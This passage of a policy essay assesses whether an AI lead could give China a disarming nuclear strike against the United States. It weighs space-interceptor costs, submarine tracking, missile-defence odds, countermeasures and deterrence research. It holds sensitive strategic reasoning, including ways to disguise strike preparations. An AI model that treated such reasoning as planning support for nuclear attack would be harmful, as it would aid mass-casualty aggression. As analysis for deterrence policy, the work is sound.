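| CBO's figure for Golden Dome | $22 million | $2.2 trillion |
| CBO's figure cut to a tenth | $2.2 million | $220 billion |
| Same cost per tonne as Starlink satellites | $1.8 million | $180 billion |
| Pimpale, including launch | $200,000 | $20 billion |

The Starlink row uses the American Physical Society's figures of about $3 million a tonne, including launch, and 600 kg for an interceptor and the platform that carries it. Unlike interceptors, Starlink's communications satellites don't need a homing sensor or a rocket that reaches 4 km a second in well under a minute.

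Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but a tenfold cut in CBO's figure would still leave the total at $220 billion. He gets to $20 billion largely by starting from a much lower price. His starting price is a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for interceptors in orbit, and equals $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. The United States cancelled the programme in 1993 without deploying any interceptors, so their actual cost is unknown.

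Automating intellectual labour may also fall short of a tenfold saving. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on making and launching rockets, including materials, components, technicians and engineers. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require eliminating two-thirds to four-fifths of the spending on making and launching rockets.

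Some of the saving would come from mass production even without AI. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand, mainly because manufacturers spread the cost of design and testing over so few units. In a run of 100,000, the design cost per unit would be small. Sensors, chips, propellant and factory work would still cost money.

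Cheaper launches would reduce the cost of missile defence only slightly. Analysts concluded that interceptors, not launch, would drive Golden Dome's cost (Albon 2025, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*). At Pimpale's figure of $1,600 a kilogram for today's Falcon 9 rocket, launching a one-tonne interceptor would cost $1.6 million, compared with CBO's figure of $22 million for the interceptor itself. Pimpale's lower figure of $100 a kilogram depends on fully reusable rockets like SpaceX's Starship, and China would need its own equivalent.

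Pimpale allows three to five years for construction, which would mean building 55 to 91 interceptors a day. Launching 100,000 tonnes would take 1,000 flights of a rocket carrying 100 tonnes, or about 4,300 flights of Falcon 9, which carries 23 tonnes. He agrees that manufacturing and launches, rather than design, would limit how fast the system could be built, and that AI may not easily replace the practical knowledge needed to run a production line.

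The interceptors would also need regular replacement. Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome could require 7,800 space interceptors* reports that those in CBO's design would orbit at 300 to 500 km, where traces of air gradually drag satellites down. CBO expects that nearly 1,600 of the 7,800 would need replacing each year. At the same rate, a constellation of 100,000 would need about 20,000 replacements a year, which would cost about $4 billion at Pimpale's price and $450 billion at CBO's.

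If AI and mass production both deliver large savings, the system seems more likely to cost around $200 billion than $20 billion. China could probably afford that over several years if its leaders thought the system would work. A stronger objection than cost is that the United States would have those years to prepare.

### How the United States could respond

Pimpale acknowledges that nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors. He expects the side with better AI to win the contest of countermeasures, as he does with mobile launchers, but some American responses would require little invention.

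Submarines could coordinate their launches so that many missiles rose from the same area at once. The Navy could refill the four unused launch tubes on each boat. It could also put more warheads on each missile, which would strain any midcourse defence backing up the orbiting interceptors. In the longer term, the United States could build missiles that burn out faster, manoeuvre during boost or release their warheads before the last stage finishes burning. It could also launch cheap decoy rockets alongside the real missiles to draw interceptors away.

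The American Physical Society puts the cost of an extra missile at about $20 million. At 3,600 interceptors per missile and Pimpale's price of $200,000 each, China would have to spend $720 million, or 36 times as much, to counter one more missile launched at the same time from the same area. This ratio leaves out the cost of a new submarine or silo, though the United States already has unused tubes and empty silos. Pimpale compares one $100,000 interceptor with a $1 million missile to argue that AI could reverse this balance, but an orbiting defence needs thousands of interceptors for every missile.

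Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem because they do not drift out of position. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of each from $70 million to about $3 million, and that each could carry many small "kill vehicles" to collide with separate warheads. He considers it highly likely that hundreds of these interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. This is a better use of cheap production, but the interceptors would have to deal with decoys in midcourse. If an orbiting defence stopped 90 per cent of missiles and a midcourse defence stopped 90 per cent of the remaining warheads, about one of a submarine's 90 warheads would get through. If decoys reduced the midcourse defence's success rate to 50 per cent, four or five would get through.

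The United States could also attack the constellation. Pimpale replies that it would have few anti-satellite weapons left after a successful first strike. But it might attack earlier. The American Physical Society warns that a rival might attack or sabotage the interceptors as they first reached orbit, before there were enough of them to be effective. Such an attack could start a war before the defence could help China win it.

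### Weapons that avoid missile defences

A defence that intercepts ballistic missiles in space could not stop cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere like small aircraft. American B-52 bombers already carry nuclear cruise missiles, and the United States is developing another, due in the 2030s, for its attack submarines. Many of China's largest cities are near the coast, within reach of a submarine offshore.

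China could shoot down cruise missiles with ordinary air defences, because most fly slower than sound. Pimpale considers them a minor threat for that reason and because he expects few of the aircraft and submarines carrying them to survive a first strike. He is probably right about bombers caught on the ground. But if China failed to find the attack submarines, the new submarine-launched cruise missile would leave it facing dozens more boats that could retaliate. China would also have to maintain dense air defences along its whole coast, as well as its ballistic missile defences.

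Hypersonic gliders are another option. They ride into space on a rocket, then glide and turn in the upper atmosphere, which makes them hard for midcourse defences to hit. An orbiting interceptor could still destroy the rocket during boost. Gliders are also heavy. Russia's largest missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three gliders. Pimpale guesses that a submarine would carry three to five.

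Russia has built an underwater drone, Poseidon, to carry a nuclear weapon to an enemy's coast. No missile defence could stop such a drone, but the United States has nothing similar. Pimpale calls these drones the least credible threat, because they are unproven, can reach only coastal targets and might be detected on the way. They are also slow, needing about 40 days to cross 9,000 km of ocean at 5 knots, but that matters less for retaliation than for a first strike.

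## Whether a Chinese AI lead could supply every part in time

A disarming strike can fail if any essential part fails, so China would need every part to work on the same day. Even if each capability is fairly good, the strike as a whole can still be unlikely to succeed.

### How the requirements multiply

Suppose ten American missile submarines are at sea, and China has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is

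0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If China had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying all ten would be about 90 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all ten, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence could make up for some of the misses. The table shows the chance that no submarine-launched warhead reaches China, assuming that each surviving submarine fires 90 warheads and the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

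| Chance of destroying each submarine | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 35% | 54% | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | 60% | 74% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Stopping 90 per cent of warheads would save many cities, but it would hardly change China's chance of escaping retaliation altogether, because about nine warheads from each surviving submarine would still get through. The table also leaves out the silos. If China had a 90 per cent chance of keeping every silo missile from getting through, the table's 74 per cent would fall to 67 per cent.

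If the submarines tend to survive or be destroyed together, China is more likely to destroy them all, but a failure would be much worse for it. In the extreme case, a breakthrough gives China a single sensor that finds all ten submarines 95 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time. The chance of destroying the whole fleet is then 95 per cent instead of 60, but the chance that all ten survive, carrying about 900 warheads, rises from practically zero to 5 per cent. On average, half a submarine survives in both cases.

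### The case that a lead would be enough

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much. He compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses an arms race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same.

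The United States could keep adding silos and submarines, but each might also cost more than China would spend to counter it. In his longer essay, Pimpale argues that past arms races ended because both sides bore similar costs and eventually preferred a treaty. A country with much better AI would have less reason to stop, because its position would improve as the race continued.

He estimates that a country could achieve a disarming capability two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. AI agents would write the software, design electronics and eventually mechanical parts, run simulations and coordinate large teams, while people carried out the experiments. Better AI would also help build its successors, so a modest lead might grow.

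Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could make leaders more willing to strike. If warheads landed within a few metres of their targets, much smaller ones could destroy silos, and he thinks civilian deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands. The lower death toll could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, though greater accuracy would not help find submarines.

The cost argument depends on the rival's costs staying the same, but a country slightly behind in AI would also be using it to cut costs. If AI halved the cost of military hardware every year, a country seven months behind would pay about 1.5 times as much as the leader (2^(7/12)). It would have to be more than three years behind to pay ten times as much. Pimpale's example also needs the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would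 only bring the interceptor's price level with the missile's.

The timetable has a similar weakness, which Pimpale acknowledges by citing Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose AI does half the work of a ten-year programme 20 times faster. The programme still takes five years and three months, because the other half takes as long as before. To finish in two years, AI would have to speed up more than 80 per cent of the work. That is plausible for signal processing, but much less so for building a fleet of satellites or submarines.

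### China as the attacker

The United States has no mobile launchers for China to find. But American submarines are spread across deep oceans, so Pimpale thinks China would have to invest heavily in satellites that could search the whole world. The table lists China's present position and what AI might add.

| China would need | Position in 2026 | What AI could speed up | Would the United States notice? |
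|---|---|---|---|
| Enough warheads ready to fire | about 410 for missiles that can reach most of the continental United States, nearly all in storage | missile guidance, but not plutonium production | probably, as crews moved and mounted warheads |
| Missiles that arrive with little warning | six submarines that usually stay near home | design of quieter submarines | yes, from shipyards and patrols |
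| The position of every US submarine at sea | sensor networks mostly in nearby waters | signal processing and drone navigation | new satellites and sensors, but not new software |
| A way to delay the launch order | unknown | finding and exploiting software flaws | only if it discovered the intrusion |
| Defences against surviving missiles | one reported test of an interceptor in orbit | design and cost of interceptors | yes, over several years |

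The plan would be ready only when the slowest of its five programmes was. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready by a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of all five being ready by then would be about 33 per cent. Excellent AI might speed up several programmes together, but it would do less to speed up warhead production. China would need a stockpile of about 1,360 warheads to send two to every US silo without using its regional weapons. At its fastest known rate of about 100 a year, it would reach that number around the end of 2033.

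China would also have to choose between surprise and protection. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because it would catch the bombers on the ground and several submarines in port. But building a constellation of interceptors would give the United States years to raise its alert level and send more submarines to sea. Without the interceptors, China would have little protection from any submarine it missed.

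A country could disguise some of the preparation. Pimpale suggests that it could pass off nuclear weapons in orbit as a space data centre, or add radar to a network of internet satellites such as China's Qianfan. A slow, deep submarine would still be difficult to detect with that radar.

He also suggests waiting for a missed submarine to reveal its position by firing, then destroying it with a nuclear weapon from orbit. A one-megaton explosion could sink a submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 km). If the weapon took five minutes to arrive and the submarine fired one missile a minute, about five missiles would already be in flight, carrying some 22 warheads. The defence would not have to stop the other three-quarters of the submarine's warheads, but China would need nuclear weapons in orbit within five minutes of wherever a submarine might be.

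### Why China might still not trust the plan

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that many countermeasures do not require AI as good as the attacker's. The United States could keep more submarines at sea, change their patrol patterns and use simple decoys. Goldstein and Salib say the weapons themselves rely on old technology and are not connected to networks that an attacker could hack directly. They are less sure about the systems that carry launch orders.

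Pimpale expects the side with better AI to innovate faster. That would be an advantage in a long contest, but China could only respond to countermeasures it knew about. If the US changed its patrol routes a week before the attack, China might not notice until it was too late.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". For example, the United States could use AI to design decoys that sound like its submarines, and test them on its own detection software.

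Decoys can waste the attacker's weapons and also cause it to miss real submarines, because search software that rejects suspected decoys may reject submarines too. If the software detected each submarine 95 per cent of the time but wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the submarines it detected, the chance of identifying all ten would fall from 60 to 36 per cent. China could attack every contact instead, but it would need many more warheads.

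According to Winter-Levy, Geist has also argued that some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The difficulty grows because each new look multiplies the number of possible tracks. Ten possible contacts in each of six looks, for example, could be joined into a million tracks. Software could discard most of them as physically impossible, but decoys that moved like submarines would leave more tracks to consider.

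Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody could rehearse the attack. This is true of the whole strike, but China could partly test its tracking by predicting when each submarine would return to port. With nine submarines at sea on 77-day patrols, about 43 patrols end each year. If China followed every one correctly for a year, and we treat each patrol as an independent trial, it could be 95 per cent confident only that it would lose track of submarines on fewer than about 7 per cent of patrols. If it lost track of 7 per cent, it would have less than an even chance of knowing where all ten submarines were.

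After four perfect years the limit would fall below 2 per cent, giving China at least about an 84 per cent chance of locating all ten. By then, though, the United States might have changed its submarines or how it used them. The test would also overstate the system's performance, since a submarine approaching port is much easier to find than one in mid-ocean.

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. China's leader would have the same problem, and would also have to trust a Rocket Force whose commanders he had recently purged. Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build modern AI models struggle to explain how a model reaches a particular conclusion. Suppose the system gave the strike a 90 per cent chance of success, but the leader thought there was a one-in-four chance that the system was badly wrong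 and the strike would fail. His overall estimate of the chance of success would then be about 68 per cent.

Leaders may choose not to use even a real advantage. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but never attacked it with them, partly because American leaders did not want to fight another war or look like the aggressor. This evidence is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small. Pimpale thinks that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may also be more willing to accept losses.

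Finally, armed forces take time to adopt what laboratories invent. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, which has to be built into other things before it is useful to a military, and warns that developing AI does not guarantee its adoption. Commanders have to test a new system, train people to use it and rewrite their plans. If China led by seven months but took 18 months to put a new model into service, while the United States took 12, only one month of the lead would remain.

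### When progress outruns adaptation

Winter-Levy sees the critical question as a comparison of two speeds: how fast a country turns AI progress into a military advantage, and how fast its rival adapts. A window of vulnerability opens if

attacker's time to build < defender's time to notice + defender's time to respond

If China could build a satellite network to search for submarines in two years, and the United States noticed after six months, it would have 18 months to respond. That is long enough to change patrols, build decoys and prepare to jam the satellites, but far too short to design and build a new class of submarine. Whether US submarines became vulnerable for a time would depend on how well the quick measures worked.

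The United States might not notice a Chinese gain in intelligence analysis, such as new software that could find submarines in data China already collects. But a programme to build thousands of satellites or interceptors would be visible long before it was finished.

Software can only find submarines that come near a sensor, and most Chinese sensors are in waters that American missile submarines have no need to enter. A secret software breakthrough would therefore be more dangerous to China than to the United States, because China's mobile launchers move beneath American satellites. The United States should worry most about Chinese equipment that is already far from China for other reasons, such as ocean-research buoys and internet satellites, because new software might let it help find submarines.

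Some people expect AI to go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Such a jump could quickly produce better designs and cyberattacks, but the hardware would still have to be built and launched. Command networks would be in the most immediate danger because attacking them takes little new equipment, though delaying orders would do little to stop the submarines from retaliating. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still want governments to prepare for a sudden jump, because it could change their assessment of deterrence.

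### Who leads in late 2026

China has so far trailed the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Other measures make the gap look smaller:

- Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports Stanford's finding, published in April, that the two countries' best models were 2.7 per cent apart.
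- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October.

A small difference in percentage scores can mean a large difference in ability, because scores bunch together once models can answer most of a test's questions. These figures also cover only released models, and a laboratory may keep better ones for its own use. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

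In November the gap seemed likely to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model.

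The Z.AI delay is partly due to American efforts to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of this method (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation can help China catch up, but it is a poor way to get ahead because it depends on someone else having the better model. Stealing an American model would at best bring China level with the United States.

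To take the lead, China would need to make its own discoveries or have more computing power. Pimpale thinks a longer race favours China, because it has more industrial capacity to build chips and power data centres. He expects both countries to be able to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers by 2030, although China still depends on older Dutch machines. A Chinese attack on Taiwan could also cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips for several years. But it would probably put US nuclear forces on alert, and China would then lose the surprise that Pimpale's plan relies on.

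China would need an AI lead much longer than today's seven-month US lead, or one that kept growing. If China led by seven months, the United States would have equally good AI seven months later, and at least 17 months left to respond before even a two-year breakout was complete.

Fast progress makes a lead of a given number of months more valuable. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks nearly four times as long.

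METR's results also suggest that Pimpale's timetable for AI is too slow. He set his scenario in 2032–38 and expected models to complete multi-day tasks independently by the early 2030s. METR found that public models can already complete tasks of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. If the trend continued, they could complete tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, in late 2028. Pimpale's earlier figure of one hour used a stricter standard, 80 per cent success, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

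METR mostly tests software work, so its trend does not show how fast China could build satellites or warheads. Adding Pimpale's two to five years to late 2028 would put a breakout between late 2030 and late 2033. The oldest American submarines would be wearing out by then, but China would probably still not have enough long-range warheads for the silos.

### Russia, Britain and France

China would also have to consider the nuclear powers it had not attacked. The NATO treaty commits Britain and France to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, though each may choose how to respond. Pimpale considers it extremely unclear whether they would retaliate. China could not rule out retaliation, especially since both governments might fear being attacked next.

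Britain and France each try to keep at least one missile submarine at sea. If China had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine it targeted, adding those two to ten American ones would lower its chance of complete success from 60 to 54 per cent. It would also have to search for submarines from two more navies, which sound different and have different patrol habits. British submarines carry the same Trident missile as American ones, so they could hit China from the Atlantic.

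Russia has no duty to defend the United States, but it might mistake a Chinese strike for an attack on itself. The shortest path from China's desert silos to the American silos crosses Russia and the Arctic. Russian warning systems would detect hundreds of missiles heading north, and commanders would have little time to work out where the missiles would land. Pimpale notes that under a policy announced in 2024, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons when it has reliable information that a massive air and space attack has been launched and is crossing its border. China could warn Moscow, but Russia might not believe a late warning, and giving it earlier would risk a leak.

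Even if Russia stayed out of the conflict, it would have reason to fear that China would attack it next, and China would have few long-range warheads left to deter it. To remove the Russian threat as well, China would have to find Russia's mobile launchers and the submarines it guards in waters near its coast, either during the attack on the United States or before Russia could put its forces on alert.

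## Whether a partial nuclear advantage would give China leverage

A Chinese first strike that destroyed most but not all of the American nuclear force would still be disastrous for China. But the ability to launch one might give China leverage in a crisis, because an American president who expected the United States to lose far more than China in a nuclear war might back down. That could happen even if the Chinese advantage was imaginary, as long as both governments believed in it. Strategists have disagreed for decades about how much such an advantage is worth.

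### Two theories of who backs down

The influential deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis thought that a crisis between two states with secure second strikes was mainly a test of resolve. Neither leader could sensibly start a nuclear war on purpose, but either could make one more likely, for example by putting forces on alert, and wait for the other to give in. The side that cared more about the outcome would accept more risk and usually win. Extra weapons would add little leverage, because a Chinese leader who expected to lose Beijing and Shanghai would take little comfort from saving ten other cities.

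In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) agrees that leaders compete by taking risks, but argues that their arsenals affect how much risk they will take, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. Supporters of damage limitation reason similarly. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

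A simple calculation shows where the theories part. Suppose a leader who stands firm gains something worth V, unless a nuclear war breaks out, which has probability p and costs C. Conceding gains nothing. Standing firm is the better choice if

(1 − p)V − pC > 0, which means p < V ÷ (V + C)

The table measures both V and C in lost cities.

| Leader's situation | Value of winning | Cost of nuclear war | Highest risk worth running |
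|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose 20 cities | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Would lose 2 cities | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Would lose 20 cities, but cares ten times as much about winning | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Would lose 2 cities, but dreads that almost as much as losing 20 | 1 | 15 | 6% |

Kroenig is right if each additional city lost matters to leaders and both sides care about the dispute roughly equally. Schelling and Jervis are right if one side cares far more than the other, or if losing two cities is so terrible that leaders see little difference between that and losing twenty.

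China would need an extraordinary advantage to limit its losses to two cities. If it sank six of eight American submarines and stopped 90 per cent of the remaining 180 warheads, 18 would still arrive. Its defences would have to stop 99 per cent to let only about two through.

China would also find it hard to persuade Washington that it could track American submarines. If it revealed their positions as proof, the US Navy would look for whatever had given them away and try to fix it. If it kept the ability secret, American leaders would not know they had a reason to back down. Missile defences are easier to demonstrate, but the United States would have years to respond while China built them.

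### What past crises show

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, drawn from a well-known database. He compared the states in pairs, for a total of 52 observations, and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get what it wanted. The result held after he allowed for conventional military strength and for the kinds of states that get into nuclear crises. In *A Test of Resolve*, Ashley and Kim reported a similar relationship after trying to correct weaknesses in earlier work.

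Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, objected that the stronger and weaker sides in Kroenig's 20 crises had won about equally often. Kroenig got 52 observations by dividing the crises into 26 pairs of states and counting each pair twice, once for each state.

Kroenig also ignored alliances. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had more nuclear weapons, which should count against his theory. But he compared the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, which had fewer weapons or none. Those comparisons gave him four observations in his favour, even though Britain and France could rely on American weapons. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the benefit of superiority disappeared.

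Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more in crises than having a larger arsenal. They warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises. If they are right, American submarines would protect US bargaining power as well as US cities.

The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) reports another test, by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin. They used crisis data up to 2010 and tried every definition of superiority, from one more weapon than the opponent to many times as many. Under the loosest definition, superiority was associated with success. When they counted only crises in which one side had at least twice as many weapons, the association disappeared. When one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred the stronger 82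 per cent of the time.

*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, the academic article on this research, explains that a much weaker state will usually give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The weak states that do enter crises are therefore unusually determined. This explains the 82 per cent, but superiority could still matter, because states that give in before a crisis never appear in the data.

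Sechser and Fuhrmann's chapter *Standoffs* covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states made a demand of another and explicitly threatened force if it refused. Nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority. China could not make Vietnam end its invasion of Cambodia in 1979, and the United States could not make Iraq leave Kuwait in 1991 without a war.

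Sechser and Fuhrmann give several reasons for these failures. Nuclear weapons cannot capture a city intact or rescue hostages. Using them would bring an international backlash, and the target doubts that the state making the demand would accept that backlash when its own survival is rarely at stake.

In an online debate, Kroenig (2013) called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results "bizarre". In 10 of the 29 versions of their analysis that included the threatening state's nuclear weapons, those weapons seemed to make its threats less successful, which Kroenig took as a sign of faulty data. He added that theorists have known since the 1960s that nuclear threats are hard to believe, and that leaders can overcome this by deliberately raising the risk of war. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that weak states often have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as protecting their reputation. They think leaders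 rarely raise the risk of war deliberately because leaders dislike losing control.

Individual crises do not settle the dispute either. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and the Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba. But the United States also had much stronger conventional forces nearby, and it secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026) that advocates of superiority leave out concessions like this one. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald suggest in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that findings conflict partly because crises work in different ways.

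These statistics are also hard to apply to a Chinese lead in AI, because most of them measure superiority by counting weapons. The US stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and would still be about two and a half times as large if China had 1,500 warheads. China would therefore count as the weaker side even if it could track most American submarines. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) criticises warhead counts for missing other capabilities and leaders' beliefs. Using Cold War archives and interviews, he found that American and Soviet leaders understood the balance subjectively and inconsistently.

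### The American monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States once had a far greater nuclear advantage than the partial one China might gain. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In those years communist governments took power across Eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by air instead of forcing its way through the blockade.

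This is good evidence that a large technical lead does not automatically give a state control over its rivals. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. A state with hundreds of ready warheads and a much stronger conventional army might have demanded more. Another government might also care less than the American one did about looking like the aggressor.

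China would be more exposed to nuclear retaliation than the United States was in 1948. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, whereas the United States could still attack Chinese cities with its surviving weapons after a partly successful Chinese strike.

### Promises to allies and a war over Taiwan

Few people doubt that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, but whether it would risk those cities to defend another country is less certain. Preble and Ruiz ask whether it would trade "Honolulu for Taipei". The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. It has none with Taiwan, but has long left open whether it would fight to protect the island.

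China can make American promises less believable without threatening US submarines. In 2016 an American president could hope to destroy most of China's few long-range missiles in a war, but China now has far more of them, and many are better protected. If the United States expected to lose twenty cities in a nuclear war instead of two, the highest risk of war it could justify for a goal it valued as much as one city would fall from 33 to 5 per cent. By Kroenig's logic, then, China gains just by taking away an American advantage.

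Nuclear weapons for regional use could add to the pressure on the United States. The Heritage Foundation (2023) warns that an adversary with more of them might use some to force the United States out of a conventional war. The US government's 2022 nuclear review, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, said China's buildup could give it new options for coercion, including military provocations against US allies. China has about 100 warheads for its DF-26 missiles, while the United States keeps no nuclear weapons on land in Asia. But the United States could answer a limited nuclear attack with cruise missiles from bombers or low-yield warheads from submarines, so China could not assume that such an attack would go unanswered.

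The most plausible use of Chinese nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan is to threaten the United States so that it does not intervene while Chinese ships, aircraft and troops attack the island. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence applies only partly to such a plan, because China would rely on conventional forces to capture Taiwan, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

Russia tried something similar when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its nuclear threats did not stop Western arms deliveries or make Ukraine surrender, but NATO countries kept their own troops out of the fighting.

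Scholars call part of this problem the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a conventional one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) tested this idea with a new dataset of nuclear capabilities. It found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher chance of conventional conflict. A more secure Chinese deterrent could therefore make a war over Taiwan more likely even if it made a nuclear first strike less attractive.

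Nuclear deterrence would protect American conventional operations as well as Chinese ones, because China would also risk retaliation if it used nuclear weapons. Which side gained would depend largely on who had the stronger forces near Taiwan and who cared more about the outcome. China probably cares more, and a lead in AI could strengthen its conventional forces.

The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that China could act more freely around Taiwan and in nearby seas if it could match US nuclear capabilities. It recommends stronger conventional forces and closer cooperation with allies, rather than more American warheads.

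### Whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible

A state might make a nuclear threat more believable by automating the launch. A leader may hesitate to start a war that would destroy their own country, but an automatic system would fire whenever its sensors indicated that the enemy had crossed a red line. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the country's leaders, it would pass launch authority to a junior officer. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a state could also use an automated threat to support an invasion.

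In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a survey experiment with more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. All participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. The researchers randomly assigned them to read either that an automated system would launch the attack or that people remained in control.

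Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made members of Parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average no more likely to believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

The nine-point difference among politicians is weak evidence. If 50 of them read each version, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a difference that size. With two groups of 500 members of the public, the margin would be about six points, so the 13-point effect is much more convincing. But the survey told people that the automated system existed. In a real crisis, they would have to decide whether Russia was bluffing, probably without seeing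 the software.

Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have automated nuclear launches might be more believable from a government that distrusts its own military. China could fit that description after purging its Rocket Force. But it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, and an automated system could not launch them until they were mounted on missiles. Automation would also require Chinese leaders to give up the tight control they have always kept. The United States and China have informally agreed not to automate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

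Even with an AI lead, China would not be the only country able to automate its threats, since the Soviet Union did much of this with Cold War technology. If the United States automated its threats too, both countries might be unable to stop a war that neither wanted.

### Why regional gains would not amount to global dominance

Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, a United States that lost the AI race would lose much of its power abroad but could still defend its territory. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because the stakes for Americans would be too low. China could use AI to win conventional wars there and elsewhere through allies and proxies. But if China tried to invade the United States, an American nuclear threat would be credible.

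The theory of resolve implies the same limit. China might care more about Taiwan than the United States does, but it could not care more than Americans do about who governs California. The United States would accept a greater risk of nuclear war as China's demands came closer to American territory or self-government. China's threats would also be less effective if Japan or South Korea responded by building nuclear weapons.

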